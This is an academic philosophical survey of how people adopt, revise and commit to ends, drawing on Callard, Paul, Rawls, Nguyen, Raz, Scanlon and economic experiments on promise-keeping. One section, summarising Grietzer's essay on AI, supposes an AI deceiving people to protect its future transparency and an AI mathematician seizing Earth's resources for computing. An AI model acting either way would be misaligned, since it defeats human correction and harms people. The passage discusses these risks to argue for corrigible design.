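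Schmidtz objects that people can settle the details of an end without questioning the end itself. Someone can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to exercise. But deliberation can also lead someone to replace an end, as Garver illustrates in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book. A person who wants to be a doctor learns more about what this involves and begins to think law school looks better. Since practising law isn't a way of being a doctor, she has replaced her end. This counts as specification only if she wanted something broader all along, such as a useful profession, and that may not be true of her.

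Richardson also denies that deliberation must stop at some ultimate principle, and holds that the person deliberating decides when to stop. Garver points out that this may be unwelcome, since someone who has secured an end by argument may later lose it to a better argument. People therefore sometimes have practical reasons to keep an end out of deliberation.

### Aspiring to something not yet understood

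Specification needs an end to start from. Suppose Marta sees little in palliative care, but suspects that the doctors who love it understand something she doesn't. She takes a placement on a hospice ward, hoping to come to see the work as they do. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard calls someone in this position an aspirant. An aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp, so she can't give the reasons that someone who already had it would give. Callard calls the reasons she does have "proleptic". Marta might get through a difficult week partly to please a consultant she admires, and partly for something in the work that she expects to appreciate better later. She would admit that pleasing the consultant isn't a good enough reason by itself.

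Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she thinks she already understands. If Marta wanted only a consultant's salary, she would be ambitious. As an aspirant, she is trying to change her values, so she must ultimately measure her progress by those of the person she is trying to become, not by the ones she has now.

Kate would have been content with any career that suited her, whereas Marta has a particular value in mind, though only a vague idea of it. An aspiration may also take years and direct much of what a person does in that time, so it is closer than Kate's search to a lasting goal about goals. But it ends when the person acquires the value, and it usually covers only one part of her life. Marta may also be wrong that there is anything to find. A man who spends years learning to appreciate fine wine may realise that he only ever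 wanted to be like his friends. His efforts could have felt to him just like those of someone who did come to value wine.

### Choosing an experience that will change one's preferences

L. A. Paul is more doubtful that people can see where such changes will lead. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she considers experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. On the standard account of rational choice, a person works out the expected value of each option *a* by multiplying the value *v* of each possible outcome *o* by its probability and adding up the results:

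*EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o)*

Paul argues that someone choosing whether to have a child can't assign a value *v(o)* to having one, because she can't know what it would be like for her. Her values may also change. Suppose Marta now values life without children at 8 and life with them at 5, but as a parent would value these lives at 3 and 9. She should stay childless according to her present values, but have a child according to those she would hold as a parent. The formula doesn't settle which values she should use, and whichever life she chose, she would be satisfied with it by the values she then had.

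Paul suggests that people can make such choices sensibly by asking whether they want to discover what the experience is like and who they would become. That desire is a preference about acquiring new preferences, so its content fits a goal about goals, but a person may need it only for that one decision.

But Marta can ask other people. If nearly all parents like her are glad they had children, that is good evidence about how she would feel. Paul grants this, but thinks that relying on such evidence alone would leave Marta's own perspective out of a very personal choice. That seems a real drawback, but people accept it all the time when they take advice. Callard objects instead that becoming a parent is seldom a single leap. People may spend years around other people's children and go on learning to value parenthood long after the birth, so they can adjust their aims along the way.

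### Boredom as a reason to drop an end

The philosopher Elijah Millgram has also studied how people give up ends. In his book *Practical Induction*, he opposes the view that all practical reasoning starts from desires that reasoning can't revise (Buckareff, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*). He thinks people learn from experience what is worth wanting. In a paper on pleasure, he describes a woman named Michelle who finds that she enjoys bringing a tree back to life. She then learns that she enjoys the challenge, which could help her choose what to try next.

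In *On Being Bored Out of Your Mind* (2004), Millgram replied to Frankfurt that final ends don't protect people from boredom, because people become bored with their final ends too. He takes this boredom as a sign that it may be time to find a different end. In *The bored mind is a guiding mind*, Elpidorou draws on psychological findings to defend a similar view, that boredom makes a person aware that her situation is unsatisfactory and motivates her to pursue a new goal.

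But boredom is an ambiguous sign. If Marta is bored by memorising drug names, she may need a better way to study rather than a different career. A father who is bored at the playground has learned little about whether to keep caring for his child. Boredom is better evidence against an end if it persists however the person pursues it. Even then, the person may have obligations to others. Finding the traffic dull doesn't release Marta from her commitment to her father to make Friday's drive.

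If Millgram is right, people can revise their final ends without having goals about their goals. They only need to get bored and then notice something more interesting. Similarly, hunger gets people to eat even if they have no goal about their blood sugar.

### A plan for a whole life

John Rawls's idea of a rational life plan gives goals about goals a much larger role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined a person's good by the life plan that would be most rational for her. Such a plan must satisfy principles of rational choice, such as taking effective means and preferring a plan that achieves everything another does and more. Among the plans that satisfy these principles, it is the one she would choose after careful deliberation with full knowledge of the relevant facts. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* finds traces of a similar idea in Aristotle, in which a man notices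 that some of his desires mean more to him than others, and that satisfying one may help or hinder another, so he plans to achieve at least the most important.

Rawls thought a plan could be vague about later years, with the person filling in the details as she goes. But he also thought the plan should influence which wants she develops, so that her aims can fit together. Someone who lived by such a plan would have, for most of her life, a goal about her goals, which she would use to select and revise the others.

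Charles Larmore, in *The Idea of a Life Plan* (1999), objected that this is the wrong ideal, though he had nothing against planning itself. He argued that some of the best things in a life are ones people didn't expect and couldn't have planned for, and that these can change their idea of what is worth wanting. Suppose Marta plans to be a surgeon, takes a job in a village practice while her father is ill, and finds that she loves it. If she judged her life by her original plan, she would have to count the job as an interruption.

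A defender of Rawls can answer that the standard is the plan Marta would have chosen with full information, which could have included the village practice. This may save Rawls's account of what is good for her, but it relies on a plan that she never made and perhaps couldn't have made, if Paul is right about how little people can know in advance. It doesn't support the idea that people actually live by life plans. It also isn't clear that they should want to. Moran sees the wish for one's pursuits to fit together as just another preference, which another person may reasonably lack.

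### Gloor on life goals and life plans

Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics, uses "life plan" for something much looser, as he summarises in a comment in the 2022 online discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* For Gloor, a life goal is something a person wants for its own sake and pursues with an optimising mindset. She looks for better ways to achieve it, cares about it outside any particular role, and tries not to lose it. A life plan is an objective she pursues without this mindset, usually because it meets needs such as status or curiosity. For example, a doctor may care a great deal about saving lives on the ward but never ask whether a different job or a donation to charity would save more. On Gloor's account, saving lives is part of that doctor's life plan but isn't a life goal.

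Gloor thinks that life goals don't come naturally to people and that nobody has to have one. People without them have only life plans. He bases this mainly on reflection about how people make decisions, and gives no figures for how many people have life goals. He thinks people choose life goals much as they choose between skiing and a weekend at home. They imagine each future and keep redescribing the options until one feels right, so the weekend at home may go from "warm and cozy" to "lazy and boring". If he is right, even a very committed person may have chosen her life goal in a less orderly way than Schmidtz or Rawls describes.

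Most life goals aren't about goals. Someone who devotes her life to reducing poverty has a goal about poverty, although her optimising mindset includes protecting that goal from change. Gloor also allows life goals that aren't outcomes, such as being a good parent. The closest he comes to a lasting goal about goals is a resolve to act on whatever values one would reach after long reflection. This would pass all four tests if a person stuck to it and acted on it, but it demands even more reflection than ordinary life goals, which Gloor already considers unnatural for people.

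He also expects changes in the two kinds of objective to feel different. Someone who abandons a life plan can easily see the change as part of growing up, but someone who loses a life goal may later say that her past self seems like a different person.

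## Can people act rationally by pursuing activities rather than goals?

Marta isn't training for anything this week, but she set her alarm for six and turned down a late drink so she could go for her morning run. Both were sensible things to do. Philosophers who ask how people choose their ends often assume that a rational person acts to bring something about, and Marta's run fits this assumption poorly. If activities like hers can justify other actions, a person could act rationally for much of her life without aiming at a final result, and might rarely need a goal about which results to aim at.

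### Complete and incomplete activities

Aristotle, in the *Metaphysics*, distinguishes activities from processes by comparing tenses. Someone who is seeing a thing has already seen it, and someone who is thinking has already thought. But someone who is building a house hasn't yet built it, and someone who is learning hasn't yet learnt. He calls building and learning "movements", which are incomplete while they go on because they haven't reached their end, whereas seeing, thinking and living well already contain their end.

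Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* makes the same contrast by comparing building a temple with seeing. Fitting the stones together is different work from fluting a column, and both are different from making the whole temple. The builders' work is complete only when the temple is finished, or over the whole time it took, whereas seeing is complete at any moment.

Walking is an awkward case because Aristotle lists it among the movements. Setiya follows scholars who think Aristotle meant walking from one place to another, and the *Ethics* describes a walk by where it starts and ends. Scholars also dispute whether the passage in the *Metaphysics* belongs there, and Myles Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, says it does not. The temple example illustrates the distinction without relying on that passage.

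In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya uses the distinction to explain why success can feel empty. Suppose Marta cares only about outcome goals. She passes pharmacology, then qualifies, then gets a consultant's post. Each success ends a project that gave her life direction, so she spends her time getting rid of the things she cares about. Setiya's main historical case is the philosopher John Stuart Mill, whose father raised him to reform the world and who had a breakdown at 20. Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realised he wouldn't. Setiya thinks Mill had treated reform as a task to finish.

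Setiya suggests reversing the order of reasons rather than giving up projects. Someone who studied Aristotle in order to write an essay would instead write the essay in order to study Aristotle. He admits that this has limits, since nobody can do philosophy without reading some book or working on some problem, and friends have to do something together. Even a life centred on atelic activities therefore includes many things to finish.

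Antti Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, thinks activities depend deeply on outcomes. A philosopher who works on a puzzle for the sake of philosophising has to take the puzzle seriously, so she can't coherently think it doesn't matter whether she solves it. A worthless aim can also spoil an activity. An accountant who does complex mathematics to cheat pensioners won't find much consolation in concentrating on the mathematics.

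Kauppinen calls a walk with no destination "strongly atelic", because it has no aim beyond itself and anyone who is walking has already succeeded. He calls parenting, governing a country and running a dog shelter "weakly atelic". Nobody can complete these activities either. Good government, for example, lasts only while people keep governing well. But each activity serves a value distinct from itself, such as a child's welfare, so people can do it well or badly. Kauppinen argues that weakly atelic activities can make a life meaningful, and that strongly atelic ones can't do so on their own.

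Meaningfulness is a higher standard than rationality. Marta's run may add no meaning to her life and still be a reasonable way to spend half an hour. Kauppinen's distinction is more useful for medicine, where she can do the activity and still fail at it. A doctor who enjoyed her consultations but never checked whether her patients got better wouldn't be practising well.

### Goals that arise within an activity

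John Dewey, the American pragmatist, also gave outcomes a place inside activities. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argued that ends, which he called "ends-in-view", are consequences people foresee while they are already doing something and use to direct what they do next. On his account, people were already shooting before they set up targets, and they set them up because aiming at something improved the shooting. Marta does much the same when she decides, halfway through a run, to reach the bridge before turning back. She has no wish to be at the bridge, but aiming for it helps her keep a pace, and she can choose a nearer tree if her knee starts to hurt.

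This describes running better than it describes Friday's drive. The hospital scheduled her father's appointment without asking Marta what she was doing that day. Dewey could say that the drive is part of the longer activity of looking after him. But the appointment, like the pass mark in pharmacology, still comes from outside the activity, and she has to fit what she does to it.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre used "practice" for a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. He counted farming as a practice, but not planting turnips. By trying to meet a practice's standards, people achieve goods internal to it, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what is worth achieving.

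MacIntyre's best-known example is a child whom an adult bribes with sweets to play chess. While she plays only for the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Once she values the particular skill and intensity that chess offers, cheating would defeat her own purpose. The sweets are an external good, because she could get them in other ways.

Medicine is a practice by this definition, and Marta's solitary running probably isn't. This affects how she acquires her goals. She may start out thinking that being a good doctor means making the right diagnosis. After working with experienced doctors, she may also come to care about knowing when to stop treatment. She would have acquired this goal by trying to practise well, without setting out to find a new one.

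### Taking up a goal for an evening

Games are a useful test because their goals are artificial. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Basketball players, for example, try to get a ball through a hoop. Suits called this the "pre-lusory" goal, meaning the goal as described without the rules. The rules forbid the easiest ways to achieve it, such as climbing a ladder. Players accept both the goal and the restrictions for the sake of the activity they make possible.

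C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for something like money. A striving player adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen played racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, but he had to try to beat her to enjoy the games. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably refuse, because the games would become lopsided. Someone who mainly wanted to win should accept. Nguyen also mentions party games such as Twister, where failing is the best part, but only if the players were really trying to succeed.

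Striving players have to put their larger purpose out of mind while they play. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who so enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly that he kept giving his father money to prolong the game. An adult who reasoned this way would pass up winning moves and could never become absorbed in a desperate struggle. Nguyen thinks people avoid this problem through "layered agency". During the game, they focus on winning and choose their moves accordingly. Their ordinary concerns remain in the background, so they would still stop for a fire alarm or a text from a friend in distress. After the game, they no longer care about the green tokens they were intent on collecting a few minutes earlier, and shovel them into a bag.

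Striving players pose a difficulty for Kauppinen's claim about the philosopher and her puzzle, because they pursue an activity for its own sake while thinking, on reflection, that its aim is unimportant. They manage this by keeping that thought separate from their play, which is easier for an hour of racquetball than for a thirty-year career.

Nguyen concludes that people can change their ends more quickly than Millgram supposed. Millgram described people as learning slowly, from experience, what is worth wanting. Nguyen argues that players aren't just pretending to want to win, because winning guides their choices during the game. He contrasts them with a con man who pretends to be in love but is guided by his wish for money.

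Elisabeth Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, thinks this reply doesn't settle the matter, because the sceptic can agree about everything the player does and feels and deny only that she really wants to win. Camp accepts that the goal is real, but doubts that people can set it aside so easily. In her experience, even absorbed players keep thinking about their relationships with the others at the table, and striving players often slip into simply wanting to win. Habits may also outlast the game, so someone who plays Monopoly to placate a child might afterwards be quicker to notice chances to exploit people who are short of money.

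Another difficulty is that in a game, somebody else has already chosen the goal. Millgram (2023), in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, points out that a person teaching a game usually begins by stating its objective, which the players can't renegotiate halfway through. Outside games, people often have to work out what to aim at. They also have to notice reasons that could come from anywhere, whereas in a game only some reasons count. A chess player may hold back a rook because moving it would endanger her queen, but not because castles are relics of feudalism. Millgram, for example, was writing in quarantine, on a trip he had planned for good reasons before an epidemic turned out to affect it.

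Games show that people can take up a goal almost at once if someone gives it to them and little else depends on it. Few of Marta's goals are like that. If she dropped medicine as easily as she drops a board game, she would waste three years of training and disappoint people who were relying on her.

A striving player does have a small goal about a goal, because she intends to become interested in winning. She resembles Kate, whose maieutic end was to find a career, except that the player expects to lose her new goal by the end of the day. Only her enjoyment of games or her friendship with the other players lasts, and neither is about goals.

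### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (2026) makes the much bolder claim that rational people don't have goals. The essay is about artificial intelligence, but its central argument is about people. Grietzer starts by asking what makes it worthwhile for friends to talk intimately or for mathematicians to work on proofs. If these activities were worthwhile only for what they led to, it would be hard to say where the good in a good life was. They would be a kind of ritual if they were worthwhile only as exercises of reason, but mathematicians plainly want to advance mathematics. Grietzer concludes that people doing these things are trying to take part excellently in something open-ended.

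Grietzer adapts MacIntyre's word "practice" for this. In his sense, a practice is a network of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for judging actions and resources for acting. He calls a practice "eudaimonic", from the Greek for flourishing, if actions that score well by its criteria reliably, though not necessarily always, lead to more actions that score well.

Grietzer takes his main example from the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists many qualities that mathematics can have, such as elegance, clarity and rigour. He observes that work that is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in others, and that the best work belongs to a larger story that is still developing. Grietzer infers that excellent mathematics is excellent partly because it builds on earlier excellent work and leads to more. He compares this to health. A tiger's health now tends to make it healthy five minutes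 later. This is part of what health means, but not all of it, since we can tell a healthy tiger from a healthy human.

If this is right, a mathematician doesn't ordinarily have to choose between doing excellent mathematics and doing the mathematics that will best promote excellence later. Grietzer makes this part of the concept of mathematical excellence, which exists only if the actions that best display it are also roughly the best at producing more of it. He calls this the "material efficacy condition". It could fail if, for example, every brilliant proof left its field with nothing further to discover. Mathematicians would then have to choose between brilliance and the future of their subject.

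Grietzer sums up how people act within a practice with the formula "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about kindness, for example, tries to increase kindness by kind means. Citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, he argues that scientists who cared only about maximising truth could be expected to resort to fraud, threats and bribery to spread it. Scientists who promote truth scientifically instead submit their work to other scientists, who can reject it. This protects science from any one person's mistaken idea of where it should go.

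Grietzer also thinks the distinction between means and ends doesn't hold within a practice. Suppose freedom reliably makes people richer, healthier and longer-lived. Because he expects real values to support one another, he would conclude that freedom is more than a means to these things, whereas someone looking for a short list of ultimate values might conclude the opposite. Similarly, Grietzer thinks people who defend research in quantum physics by mentioning its technological uses are giving evidence that it is a fruitful part of science as a whole, not reducing its value to those uses.

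This is a plausible account of how people argue about what is worth doing. But a practice's ability to keep itself going is weak evidence that it is worth joining. A family feud also consists of actions that lead to more such actions, and the families may have exacting standards for revenge. Grietzer accepts that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves too.

Kindness and honesty apply to everything a person does, and Grietzer proposes a rule for acting on them. Each possible action *a* has a kindness rating *k(a)*, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

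*V(a) = f(k(a)) + g(E[K | a])*

Here *E[K | a]* is the total kindness Marta can expect of her own later actions if she does *a*. Both *f* and *g* are bounded, and *g* has the narrower range. If *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3, Marta would accept losing one point on *f* to gain two on *g*. But no amount of future kindness could make up for losing six points on *f*, since *g* can add at most three. In a note, Grietzer suggests adding a term for other people's later kindness.

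Grietzer concludes that developers of artificial agents should aim for systems that promote transparency transparently, and that value niceness and "corrigibility", or openness to human correction, in the same way. A system that tried to maximise its own lifetime transparency might deceive people now to prevent them from making it less transparent later, which a system that promoted transparency transparently would not do. He considers fixed prohibitions a poor substitute because an advanced system may find ways round them.

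Grietzer doesn't think that devotion to a practice such as mathematics would make a system safe by itself. An AI mathematician might seize the Earth's resources for computing power. It is hard to say whether that would count as doing mathematics, since human mathematicians also do other things to support their work, such as taking the bus to the office. Grietzer therefore wants virtues such as kindness and honesty to govern how a system carries out every practice. He sets out conditions that training would have to meet, for example that rewarding kind actions in familiar cases makes a system kinder in new ones, but he reports no experiments.

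### Where results still matter

Practices involve many outcome goals. A mathematician wants to prove a particular theorem, and a surgeon wants to stop a patient's bleeding. Grietzer can accept this, because he mainly denies that people direct their actions at some final goal. But then the claim that rational people don't have goals is an exaggeration. He has a better case for saying that a person's goals needn't all serve one final outcome.

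It is harder to see how a person could choose between activities without some further standard. Marta has a free hour and could run, study or visit her father. She may know what would make each go well and still not know which to choose. Grietzer raises this problem and answers that people should balance their practices carefully, kindly, honestly and so on. Doing this honestly would stop Marta from lying to her father about why she isn't coming, but Grietzer's answer doesn't settle how she should spend the hour.

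MacIntyre thought such choices would be arbitrary unless people had some idea of what makes a whole life good. In *After Virtue*, he described the good life as one spent seeking the good life. A person who lived that way would have a lifelong goal about her goals.

But Marta can often do without a further goal by choosing what best fits her other ends, as Richardson proposed. She could visit her father today, because she hasn't seen him for a week, and run tomorrow. A routine of running before breakfast would prevent many of these conflicts. These methods work less well if she has to choose between a job in another city and living near her father. She may then need to ask which activities to build her life around, though she could stop asking once she had decided.

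In an emergency, the result can matter most. If Marta's father collapses while they are playing chess, she should stop playing and try to restart his heart. She can do this because she still cares about him while she is trying to win, so playing safely depends on her having ends outside the game. Kauppinen's account also allows for this, because looking after someone includes caring how they are.

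Emergencies are harder for Grietzer, who claims only that excellent actions are the most useful in ordinary circumstances. In his own example of an exception, a billionaire promises $100 billion to mathematics if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. Grietzer's rule for kindness, applied to mathematics, might let Lurie accept, since an afternoon of long division is a small sacrifice. But it would forbid a large sacrifice of present excellence, whatever the benefit. Grietzer considers this an advantage, because someone who would be cruel for the sake of future kindness has probably misunderstood kindness. That is a good reason for caution when the benefit is distant and vague, but a weaker one when the benefit is immediate and easy to check, such as a person's pulse.

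A defender of goals can redescribe a practice as a goal, just as one can redescribe a promise, and say that Marta's goal is to practise medicine excellently. Grietzer grants that this is always possible, but he opposes reasoning in which the value of a result hardly depends on whether the agent herself did a particular act. Suppose Marta could win funding for a clinic full of excellent doctors by faking a drug trial. She should fake it if her goal is for there to be as much excellent medicine as possible, but not if her goal is to practise excellently herself.

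The redescription is therefore harmless, provided that it includes how Marta acts as well as what results. Practising excellently is then much the same goal as being a good doctor, and it is no more a goal about goals. People in a practice do sometimes revise what they aim at, however. Tao thinks mathematicians should keep debating what counts as good work in their field. Millgram notes that analytic philosophers have regularly renegotiated the rules of their subject and have readmitted a style of argument that its founders rejected. A philosopher can join such a debate when it comes up and still spend most of her working life on philosophical problems.

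## What are people committed to when they make promises and resolutions?

Marta's drive to the hospital on Friday is over once her father reaches the clinic, so it resembles an outcome goal more than an activity like her running, but she seems to be committed to more than getting him there. Suppose that on Thursday night a classmate who is close to failing asks for her help on Friday morning. Her father could take a taxi at little cost, and the help would do the classmate a lot of good. If Marta cared only about results, she would order the taxi. Most people would think that she should drive, or at least ring her father first and ask him to release her from her promise.

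She would also owe a lift to a neighbour she hardly knew if she had promised one, so she doesn't owe him the lift only because it is part of looking after him.

### Reasons to set other reasons aside

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained this with the idea of an exclusionary reason, introduced in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. On his account, Marta's promise gives her an ordinary reason to drive and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the considerations against driving. The excluded considerations are still good ones, and she may think about them, but she shouldn't stay at home because of them.

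On Raz's account, a promise excludes some competing reasons rather than simply outweighing them. Suppose Marta has promised someone a lift, and the promise has a weight of 10. She is tired (4), has revision to do (4) and dislikes driving in the rain (3). These reasons add up to 11, so she should stay at home if she simply weighs everything. If the promise excludes all three, their total doesn't matter. Giving the promise a weight of 100 would also mean that she should go, but it might then outweigh stopping to help at a road accident. Raz avoids this problem because exclusionary reasons have a limited scope, and a promise of a lift doesn't exclude an emergency.

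People still have to decide which considerations a promise excludes. The classmate's request is a hard case, since Marta may have to judge how serious it is before she can say whether her promise excludes it, and that looks a lot like weighing. Raz's account seems most useful for the many small considerations that people bound by a promise don't stop to weigh.

Marta has committed only to driving. She can have an exclusionary reason, which is a reason about other reasons, without having a goal about her other goals. She will probably take those goals up again unchanged on Friday afternoon.

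### What the other person expects

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon started from the person who receives the promise. He argued that breaking a promise is wrong for much the same reason as misleading people in other ways about what one will do. Roughly, if Marta knows that her father wants to be sure of a lift, deliberately assures him that he will have one, and they both understand this, she must give him one unless he agrees otherwise or she has a special justification.

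Scanlon thought such obligations could arise without any social practice of promising. He imagined two strangers on opposite banks of a river, each of whom has found the other's hunting weapon. If one gets the other to throw a weapon back first by leading him to expect the same in return, and then walks off with both weapons, he does wrong, even if neither has ever heard of a promise.

Raz, by contrast, held that to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation, and that people have good reason to want the power to bind themselves in this way. The two accounts differ if Marta has let her father down so often that he no longer believes her. He hears her promise, nods and books a taxi. On Raz's view she can still be bound, because she has given her word and he hasn't released her. Scanlon's principle doesn't clearly apply, because she has no good reason to think she has assured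 him of anything.

Scanlon's account also risks being circular. Marta's father can be confident that she will come if he thinks she is obliged to, but on this account she is obliged to come only if he is confident. Scanlon replied that a weaker duty, to take care not to mislead people, can provide the initial confidence. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), argued that this isn't enough and that a full explanation also needs the social practice of promising.

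### Experiments on guilt and on keeping one's word

Economists have studied a related question about motives. People might keep promises because they dislike disappointing someone, or because they dislike breaking their word.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students in California for a game played once. Player A could opt out, which gave each player $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 and A $12, but A got nothing if the die came up one. An A player who trusted B and got nothing therefore couldn't be sure that B had been selfish.

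Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people are "guilt averse", meaning that they suffer when they think they have given someone less than that person expected. They wrote B's payoff from not rolling as

*14 − γ × 10τ*

Here *τ* is how likely B thinks A considered a roll to be, 10 is the average number of dollars A gets from a roll, and *γ* is B's sensitivity to guilt. B should roll if keeping the money is worth less to him than the $10 he would get by rolling. Suppose *γ* is 0.6. If B thinks A expected him to roll with 50% probability, keeping the money is worth 11 to him, so he keeps it. If he thinks A expected a roll with 80% probability, keeping it is worth only 9.2, so he rolls. A promise can therefore change what B does just by raising how likely he thinks A considers a roll.

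When nobody could send messages, 20 of 45 B players (44%) chose to roll. When B could first send A a handwritten note, 28 of 42 (67%) did. Notes from A to B made no significant difference. Across two versions of the game with notes from B, 79% of those who wrote a promise rolled, compared with 33% of those who didn't. B players who rolled also thought A had considered rolling more likely, as guilt aversion predicts.

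But a B player who had already decided to roll might assume that A could predict this, so his decision could explain his belief rather than the reverse. Promises and expectations also rose together, so the experiment couldn't show which of them mattered.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate them. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange messages in pairs over eight rounds, with a new partner each time. Most promised to roll if chosen. After the messages, the computer picked one of each pair to choose between €14 for himself and a roll with the same payoffs as before, in euros. In half the pairs, the computer then replaced the other person with someone from a different pair. The chooser knew about the switch and could read what his new partner had been told. The new partner didn't know, so expected just as much as if nothing had changed.

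Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their own word. Among people who had promised to roll, 73% did so for the person they had promised, but only 54% did so for a new partner who held someone else's promise. They believed both partners expected nearly the same of them (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1), so if they only wanted to avoid disappointing others, they should have rolled about equally often for each. When the new partner had received no promise, they thought he expected much less (0.62), yet 52% still rolled, so a promise from someone else made little difference to what they did.

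This is good evidence against simple guilt aversion in that game, but it doesn't favour Raz over Scanlon. Scanlon's principle covers expectations that a person has deliberately created, and a chooser with a new partner hadn't created that partner's. Both philosophers would say that the first promise bound him and the second didn't. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer tested something closer to Scanlon's idea in *Promises and Expectations* (2017). They used an unreliable random device to raise or lower what people expected after receiving a promise, and found that promisers were more generous when expectations were higher. They suggested that guilt about disappointing people depends on having promised them something.

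Vanberg had also changed the game by letting players chat back and forth before they knew which of them would be the chooser, so they could each agree to roll if the other would. In *Promises and Partner-Switch*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021) applied his switching method to the original trust game, in which only B sends a message and only B can be tempted to keep the money. They tested 226 students in Rome. The table gives the share who rolled among people who had made a promise themselves.

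| What the final partner had received | Vanberg, Jena | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, Rome |
|---|---|---|
| A promise from the chooser | 73% | 74% |
| A promise from someone else | 54% | 70% |
| No promise from anyone | 52% | 59% |

In Rome, people kept a stranger's promise almost as often as their own, and they kept both significantly more often than they rolled for a partner who had received no promise. Guilt aversion predicts this result, but Vanberg found the opposite. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that Vanberg's players felt bound by an informal agreement, which may be different from a one-sided promise. This explanation is plausible, and an earlier experiment by the same three economists and Francesco Passarelli, which stayed close to Vanberg's game, had produced results consistent with his. But the game, the messages and the country all differed between Jena and Rome, so the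 comparison can't show which of these caused the different results.

The Rome results also suggest that people who make promises differ from those who don't. Among players whose partners had received no promise from anyone, 59% of those who had made a promise to somebody else rolled, compared with 39% of those who had made none. So some of the large gap between promisers and others in the trust game probably comes from who chooses to promise. The wording of a promise may matter too. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players who could send only a ready-made promise or nothing behaved much as players did when they couldn't communicate.

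These findings come from strangers playing for a few euros, so they may not apply as well to Marta, who will see her father again on Sunday. Still, neither motive involves a goal about goals. A guilt-averse player cares how well someone else does compared with what that person expected, and a player who wants to keep his word cares about his own conduct. Either player could keep all his promises without ever considering which goals to have.

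### Promises to oneself

On Sunday evening Marta resolves to run at six every weekday until her exam. If this is a promise to herself, she can release herself from it as soon as the alarm goes off, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that, for this reason, someone bound only to himself isn't bound.

The philosopher Richard Holton's account of resolutions doesn't need a second party. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he treats a resolution as an intention that a person forms to withstand desires or beliefs she expects to have later. Bratman had already argued that intentions in general resist reconsideration. A resolution is special because Marta forms it with a particular temptation in mind, in her case a warm bed.

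Holton uses this to distinguish two failures that philosophers had often treated as one. The first is acting against one's own judgment of what is best. The second, which he considers the ordinary meaning of weakness of will, is giving up a resolution too readily. A person can do the second without the first, because temptation often changes their judgment before they act. On Wednesday it is raining, and by five past six Marta sincerely believes that another hour's sleep would help her study. If she stays in bed, she is doing what she now thinks best, but she is still weak-willed, because she made the resolution to defeat exactly this sort of thought.

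Holton argues that even if she now thinks she should sleep, it can be rational not to reopen the question and to get up as she resolved. She does better over the months if she tends not to reconsider a resolution when she faces the temptation it was meant to overcome, or when she is in a poor state to judge. She should reconsider if her reasons for making it no longer hold, for instance if she has a fever. She may remind herself why she wanted to run, as long as she doesn't start deliberating again. This view avoids the bootstrapping problem because the resolution needn't create a new reason to run.

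This depends on people being able to resist temptation without changing their minds. Holton compared willpower to a muscle that tires with use, drawing on experiments by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and others. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues published a replication in 23 laboratories that found almost no sign of this tiring. That undermines the comparison, though people could still resist temptation in some other way.

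Holton suggests that a resolution involves two intentions, one to do the thing and another not to let the first be deflected. Although the second is about an intention, Marta's resolution is best understood as a firm intention about running, with some protection attached. She wants to protect her intention only because she wants to run. If a friend started knocking on her door at six and she always went along happily, she would lose nothing by forgetting that she had ever resolved to do it. As with policies, though, it matters what the resolution is about. If she resolved to find a career worth caring about by the end of the year, or to stop being so ambitious, her resolution would itself be about her goals.

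### How much commitment a good life needs

Marta's promise binds her for a morning and her resolution for a few months. People also commit themselves to marriages, careers and causes with no planned end. In *What Good Is Commitment?* (2009), the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun distinguishes such commitments from provisional plans. Someone with a provisional plan to practise medicine continues while it seems worth doing, and is ready to change course if something better turns up. Someone committed to medicine intends to stay with it even if her feelings and opportunities change, and is prepared to work at staying.

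Commitment in this sense is closer to a lasting goal about goals than a promise or an ordinary resolution is. If Marta is committed to medicine, she aims to practise it and also to keep that aim. The second aim could last for decades and lead her to turn down the summer job at the bank.

Calhoun doubts that people need to live by commitments. Philosophers have often supposed that without them a person would have no real identity, or that her life would lack meaning. Calhoun argues that someone who lives by provisional plans can still have much of what these philosophers value, including caring about things, planning ahead and becoming absorbed in work. She concludes that commitment is one way of living over time, which suits some people better than others, and that a good life may contain little of it.

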